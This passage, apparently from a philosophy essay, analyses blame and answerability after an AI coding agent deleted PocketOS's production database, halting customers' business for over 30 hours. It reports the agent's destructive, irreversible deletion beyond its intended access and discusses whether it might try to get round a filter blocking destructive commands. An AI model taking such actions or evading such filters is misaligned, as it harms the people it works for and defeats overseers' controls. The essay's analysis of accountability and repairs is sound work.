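| Deciding whether to withdraw a model | Keeping it would do more harm than replacing it | Measured tendencies of the model and its alternatives |
| Reassuring a victim | Someone has acknowledged the harm and reduced the risk | A truthful account of the events and the repair |

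Indeterminacy causes the most trouble for blame. Many people think responsibility requires free will, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends relatively modest conditions for it. The system must be an intentional agent with alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. The PocketOS agent might meet these conditions even if there were no fact about which desire moved it, as long as every good interpretation traced the deletion to some belief and desire. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes theories on which blame is a moral demand that its target must be able to understand, and nobody has shown that the agent could understand such a demand. The severity of blame also depends on whether the deletion was a blunder or showed disregard for users' interests. If that is indeterminate,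 we can criticise the agent for failing to check, but not for disregard.

Holding people answerable is easier. Crane writes of "systemic failures" at two vendors. On Kiener's conditions, Railway is answerable for issuing such a powerful token, and Cursor and Anthropic for supplying the agent. PocketOS is answerable to its customers for leaving the token where the agent could find it. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete volumes, so it makes little sense to ask why they gave an agent that power. But we may still ask them to justify their ignorance, as Hubbs points out about a man who unknowingly pumps poisoned water. A record of who created the token, and of what Railway had told them about it, would help to show whether that ignorance was justified.

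Some repairs work whatever the agent's reason was. A token that can only manage domains cannot delete a volume, and a delay gives people time to cancel a deletion. Other repairs, such as a filter that blocks destructive commands, may fail if the agent tries to get round them. Developers might hope to predict whether it would try from whether it blundered or knowingly broke the rules. If no fact settles which it did, they can instead install the filter in a test environment and count how often the agent looks for another way to delete the data.

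A single deletion would not be enough reason to withdraw Opus 4.6. Anthropic's tests found it more careful about destructive steps than its predecessor, so a company that went back to the older model might lose more data. Without a motive to help them predict its behaviour, developers would have to test the model more widely or give it less access.

PocketOS's customers most needed reassurance after the deletion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of them. A car rental company wants to know what happened to its bookings and whether it could happen again. PocketOS could answer by describing the token, the command and the recovery, accepting its own part and saying what it has changed. The agent's confession adds little, since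 the next session may not remember it. If a customer asks why the agent chose to delete the volume, PocketOS can honestly say that it does not know and that there may be no single reason.
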